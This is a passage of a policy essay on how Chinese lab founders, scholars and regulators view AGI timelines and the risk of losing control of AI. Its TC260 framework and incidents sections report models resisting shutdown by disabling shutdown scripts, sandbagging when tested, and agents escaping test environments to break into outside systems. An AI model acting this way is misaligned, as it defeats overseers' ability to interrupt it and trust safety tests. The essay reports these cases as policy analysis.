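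Qian's point about evaluation may help explain the difference. A lab that rarely tests its models for deception or self-replication is unlikely to find either, so its engineers may conclude that the models are too weak to be dangerous. The lack of published evaluations is consistent with this explanation, although some labs may be testing privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

### Political caution

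Chinese founders have reason to be careful about sounding like American advocates of a slowdown. In September, China's foreign ministry called American appeals to slow AI innovation "fearmongering". If a founder had made the same appeal that week, he or she would have been contradicting the government.

But this doesn't explain why a founder would avoid the subject of control altogether. Xi said in a July speech in Shanghai that AI should always be under human control, and China's internet regulator had already written about AI competing with humans for control. After that, a lab leader could have promised more research on control and presented it as support for official policy. Tang published his letter six days before the speech, so he did not wait for it, although Xi had probably raised the subject before.

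Caution is therefore probably a better explanation of why Chinese founders don't call for a pause than of why most of them say so little about losing control. It may also affect how founders talk about that risk. Tang, for example, included national strategy and national law in his safety plan, which made it easier for officials to approve of.

### Commercial pressure

Companies that need investors may not want to advertise that their product could become dangerous. The *Economic Observer* commentary argues that competition gives firms no incentive to slow work on self-improvement unless outsiders force them to. Talk of slowing down has also hurt share prices. In September, shares in the two AI model companies listed in Hong Kong fell sharply, which Yicai attributed to new fundraising and signs of a slowdown at foreign AI companies.

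Tang's example suggests that a company can talk about safety and still raise money. Zhipu's shares had just fallen by more than 19 per cent as early investors became free to sell, according to DoNews. Tang responded with a letter that stressed safety more than anything else in the plan. The day before, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had sent a letter that Webull says showed an "all in" attitude to AGI. American companies face the same pressure and talk about catastrophe far more. Anthropic, for example, was preparing for a public listing when its chief executive called for slower development.

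Commercial pressure may keep a worried founder quiet, but DeepSeek is the hardest case to explain this way. Until 2026 it had no outside investors and little interest in profit, so Liang could have warned about AGI at almost no commercial cost. He does not seem to have done so, and commercial pressure can't have been the main reason for his silence in those years.

### Leaving safety to the state

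Chinese lab leaders may also regard safety as the government's job. The state already decides which chatbots companies may release and what they may say, so companies are used to waiting for instructions. A state-backed laboratory published tests for frontier risks while the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not yet fulfilled them. Tang, whose company started with state backing, would take some of his model's values directly from national law.

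The evidence that the labs expect the state to handle the problem is indirect, and some statements suggest otherwise. Zhang Peng described safety as a responsibility that comes with working on AGI, and Chen Deli wanted technology companies to be society's defenders. Tang promised to spend Zhipu's own resources on interpretability, which he would have less reason to do if he thought the state would handle the problem.

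Tang's letter suggests a division of labour in which the state decides what AI may do and the company works out how to make it obey. This could work well for content rules, because officials can check compliance by reading a chatbot's answers, but they can't tell from those answers whether a model is deceiving its developers. Only people with access to the model's internal workings and training could look for that, and most of them work for the labs.

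## Does expecting AGI soon raise concern about catastrophe?

Among the Chinese figures who have made their views known, the date by which someone expects AGI is a poor predictor of how much they worry about catastrophe. Tang Jie and Liang Wenfeng are both trying to build AGI, and both expect AI to help design its own successors, but only Tang has said much in public about keeping such systems under control. Chinese leaders might therefore come to believe AGI is near without taking catastrophe seriously.

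### The argument in numbers

The argument assumes that only a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, and that people plan for a limited period, such as the five years of a Five-Year Plan. So they should care about loss of control in proportion to the chance that very capable AI arrives within that period. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 has more reason to be alarmed now than someone who expects it in 2070 and can leave the problem to a successor.

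Suppose, using invented numbers, that two officials agree AGI would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if anyone built it. One thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, so for her the chance that AGI arrives by then and causes a catastrophe is 0.25 per cent. Her colleague thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, so for him it is 2.5 per cent. He has ten times as much reason to worry, only because he thinks AGI is more likely to arrive by 2030.

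Changing one assumption is enough to close the tenfold gap. If she thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, she would also reach 2.5 per cent. If she instead looked further ahead and saw a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, the chance of catastrophe over that period would be 3 per cent, even with her original estimate of the risk once AGI arrives.

Weaker AI might also be able to cause a catastrophe, for example by attacking power grids. If both officials put the chance of that at 1 per cent by 2030 in a world without AGI, her total rises to 1.2 per cent and his to 3 per cent, only two and a half times hers. But if AGI came by 2030, there would be little time to learn how to control it. He might therefore raise his estimate of the danger from 5 to 10 per cent, which would widen the gap again.

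### Where people stand

The table sorts some prominent people and one official body by their public statements. Several have given no clear date for AGI, so the table has a third column for them.

| | Expects AGI soon | Expects it late or doubts it | No clear date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concern about losing control | Tang Jie (Zhipu) | Huang Tiejun (around 2045) | Zeng Yi; the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 |
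| Little said about it, or other dangers ranked higher | Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek); Eddie Wu (Alibaba) | Di Dongsheng | Chen Yixin, state security minister |

Sinification translated an essay on AI strategy by the scholar Di, who compares America's pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment and expects the country's "AI bubble" to burst. He still worries about AI, but mainly about unemployment and inequality.

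Concern about catastrophe does not simply follow timelines. Liang and Wu expect AGI soon but are not publicly warning about loss of control, though they may worry in private. The clearer counterexample is Huang, who does not expect AGI soon but signed a letter asking for a pause.

The views of a handful of well-known people can't rule out a weaker tendency, among thousands of researchers, for those who expect AGI sooner to worry more about catastrophe. The 2023 international survey offers only mixed support for this. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than others but were more worried on only one of two questions.

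Even a strong link would not show that short timelines cause concern, because better models can lead people both to expect AGI sooner and to see new ways for AI to go wrong. Tang, for instance, may have shortened his timeline before he stressed safety in his July letter, but the reason he gave there was that foreign companies saw risks in their best models.

### Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Zeng Yi, who builds brain-inspired AI and ran the 2021 survey in China, has made one of the clearest Chinese cases for delay. In a conversation with the *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. He regards AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. Superintelligence, in his view, would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing with its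 own consciousness, and people would often be unable to understand what it thought or did.

Zeng worries that such a system would be so capable that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could lead to disaster. He doubts that the usual way of teaching AI to behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would prevent this. People judge a model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. That becomes difficult if the people can no longer follow what the system is doing.

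Zeng would like superintelligence to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of obeying external rules. It is not clear how anyone would do this. A machine that worked out its own morality might reach conclusions that people found appalling, and they would need some way to find out before it acted. His case for going slowly doesn't depend on this solution and is stronger if no solution exists. He says it is better "to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk something irreversible.

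He did not tie this advice to a date. His research suggests he doubts that language models can become superintelligent, since he thinks building truly meaningful AI requires copying the brain's structure. But he could think today's models are the wrong starting point and still expect a better one soon, so counting him among those with long timelines would be a guess.

Some of his concern has nothing to do with superintelligence, and an official who expected no AGI this century could share it. In September 2026 he discussed the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. 青州广电, a local broadcaster in Shandong, reported his comments in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). He said the agents had not meant to harm anyone, but had learned unacceptable ways of solving problems from what people put on the internet, and nobody had taught them well enough not to use them. He thought that good safeguards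 and outside supervision would have prevented most such cases, and called for neutral bodies to monitor companies, because companies don't know all the new risks themselves.

### The regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework under the oversight of the country's internet regulator, one each September from 2024 to 2026. Each new edition has treated loss of control more seriously than the last, but none states when AI might become capable of it.

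The framework's 2024 edition warned that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first, according to the Straits Times article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the regulator's website, called this change a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework. He said its aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival.

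The possibility of a sudden leap in AI ability is a reason to prepare even without a timeline. If AI improved steadily, officials could wait to act until it came close to human ability. But a leap might leave them no time, so they would have to prepare while AI still looked harmless.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, saying in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, as models learn on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The preface doesn't mention AGI or suggest a date. Elsewhere, the framework calls for research into shared international rules on catastrophic risks, and for prompt action against dangers to human survival.

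The drafters also describe behaviour that AI companies and researchers have reported. Some models refused to shut down when told to and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee says such behaviour makes it harder to operate or interrupt models and to trust safety tests.

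This framework is the strongest evidence in the table that a Chinese body can worry about losing control of AI without forecasting AGI. It doesn't show how likely its drafters think a catastrophe is, because it catalogues many kinds of risk, including invented answers, biased algorithms and badly labelled data, and listing a risk doesn't mean they expect it soon.

The framework isn't binding either. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar quoted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes it as guidance, though he expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The committee says its first priority is to promote innovation.

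Other rules have more force, but they deal with AI agents that already exist. In May 2026 the regulator and two other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

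### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranked the dangers very differently in an essay of 13 September 2026, a day before the new framework came out. He wrote that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He was most concerned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and social media bots to spread political rumours and turn people against one another. Thorbecke writes that Chen's second concern was cyberthreats, including the easier theft of sensitive and personal information.

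Chen also warned that countries that lead in AI might impose technology controls in the name of national security and monopolise industry standards. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. In every case, the danger he describes comes from people using AI against China.

*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French introduction to the essay, concludes that the Party worries mainly about its hold on politics and that both China's leaders and its technology bosses have said little publicly about runaway AI. This describes Chen and Liang well, but it overlooks Tang's letter and the warnings from China's two most senior leaders. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that people could not ignore the growing risks of "losing control of technology" (The Standard, *China premier urges AI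 governance to avoid 'losing control'*). Xi spoke of loss of control in July.

Chen's ranking is also what one would expect from the head of the intelligence service, who is responsible for dealing with foreign influence and espionage. His priorities may therefore differ from Xi's. The magazine that published his essay belongs to the regulator that oversees the framework. Within two days, one part of the Chinese state published a warning about foreign enemies and another part published one about models that refuse to shut down.

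The Party's concern with control could make it more alert to rogue AI, whether or not it believes AGI is near. It expects every powerful organisation to answer to it, so it has reason to dislike a machine that nobody controls. But this concern would tend to produce rules for things officials can already see, such as chatbots and agents, more than research on systems that don't exist yet.

### Incidents in 2026

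The attack on Hugging Face in July gave Chinese officials and scholars a real example to discuss. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told 青州广电 that people could now investigate and reconstruct risks they had previously explored only through scenarios. The Australian prime minister described another case at the United Nations in September. An OpenAI agent had entered a government website on health insurance statistics without authorisation in June, and OpenAI didn't tell Australia until 10 September.

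On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, the new framework described such an attack.

But these incidents can't explain where the concern came from. The regulator's committee wrote about AI competing with humans for control in 2024. The rules on agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a risk, date from May 2026, and Li Qiang gave his speech in June. All of this came before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents probably made existing concerns more concrete and more prominent.

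The incidents give an official reason to think that AI well short of AGI is more likely to cause serious harm, so they can make her more worried without changing when she expects AGI. They also make it harder to treat loss of control as an American problem, because in August Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Chinese reactions to American calls for a slowdown

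On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a safety proposal to slow frontier AI. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a version of the Straits Times report, adds that a *China Daily* editorial called Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the three men's plan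 to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The suspicion is reasonable about the chip controls, because Amodei openly asked for them. Two months later the US government restricted Chinese access to data centres abroad, though it may have had its own reasons. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in *Global Times*, went further, citing Chinese experts who said that Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed one shared the aim of containing China. This theory is very hard to test, since any American position on the speed of AI would confirm it.

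Chinese officials reject a slowdown because they suspect American motives, but that doesn't show that they dismiss the danger. TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on 14 September, the same day the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". The next day the ministry's spokesman took a milder tone, saying that AI was developing at an "incredible speed" and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it "getting out of control", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). *Global Times* itself argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely.

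*China Daily* had printed Zeng's call to slow down in February, seven months before its editorial against the Americans, with a note that his views were not necessarily its own. Still, this suggests that a Chinese scientist could propose in the state press that all countries slow down, and that the editors objected more to Amodei's terms than to slowing down itself.

Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". He may be right about experts, but the difference in priorities matters a great deal if one side decides it should slow down and the other doesn't.

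### Whether believers would slow down or race

Leaders who came to believe that AGI was near might worry more about catastrophe and still try to build AGI faster. Suppose a leader rates the harm from a catastrophe at 100 and the harm from a rival country building AGI first at 20. The table shows how the leader might weigh the choice. The numbers are invented and apply only if somebody builds AGI.

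| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance the rival is first | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 5% | 50% | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Only his country slows down | 4% | 80% | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Only the rival slows down | 4% | 20% | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Both slow down | 2% | 50% | 2 + 10 = 12 |

Both countries would be better off slowing down together than racing. But whatever the rival does, this leader lowers his own costs by racing.

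A shorter timeline doesn't change that. If the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 5 to 50 per cent, all four expected losses grow tenfold and their order stays the same. He has more reason to fear both a catastrophe and coming second, in equal proportion. A larger danger could change his mind if his own restraint would reduce it. If racing carried a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and slowing down on his own cut it to 8 per cent, he would do slightly better by slowing down, with an expected loss of 24 instead of 25.

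The clearest recent statement of the racing view comes from Donald Trump, who in September dismissed the calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The evidence from China is thinner. Takvim's *Nükleerden bile tehlikeli! Henry Kissinger’ın Çinlilerle yaptığı ziyaretin perde arkasındaki konu*, a Turkish newspaper's summary of a 2024 article in *The Economist*, says that most Chinese security officials saw falling behind America as a greater risk than AI itself. The industry ministry, by contrast, had told researchers to test models for threats to humans. This account is second-hand and more than two years old. It also doesn't say whether the security officials expected AGI, and they could fear falling behind in ordinary military or industrial AI.

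Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, comes closest to a Chinese believer in AGI who wants to keep developing it. He thinks the move from weak to strong AI has begun. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, he rejected the American appeals to slow down and said "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

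Yet Gao does take the danger into account. He said any restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, not to AI progress as a whole. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, regulators following Gao's approach might act only after a dangerous system had appeared.

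The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, but neither Gao nor Gong Ke, the AI strategist from Nankai University, was persuaded to support a slowdown. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and that AI was a system people had engineered, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He compared it to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and constant innovation. The comparison works well for faults that engineers can fix after studying an accident, but much less well for an accident that kills everyone who could investigate it.

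Gong did want to require companies to report AI incidents. He also suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other, so that the notification channel they announced in September could start working. By December the channel's status was unclear.
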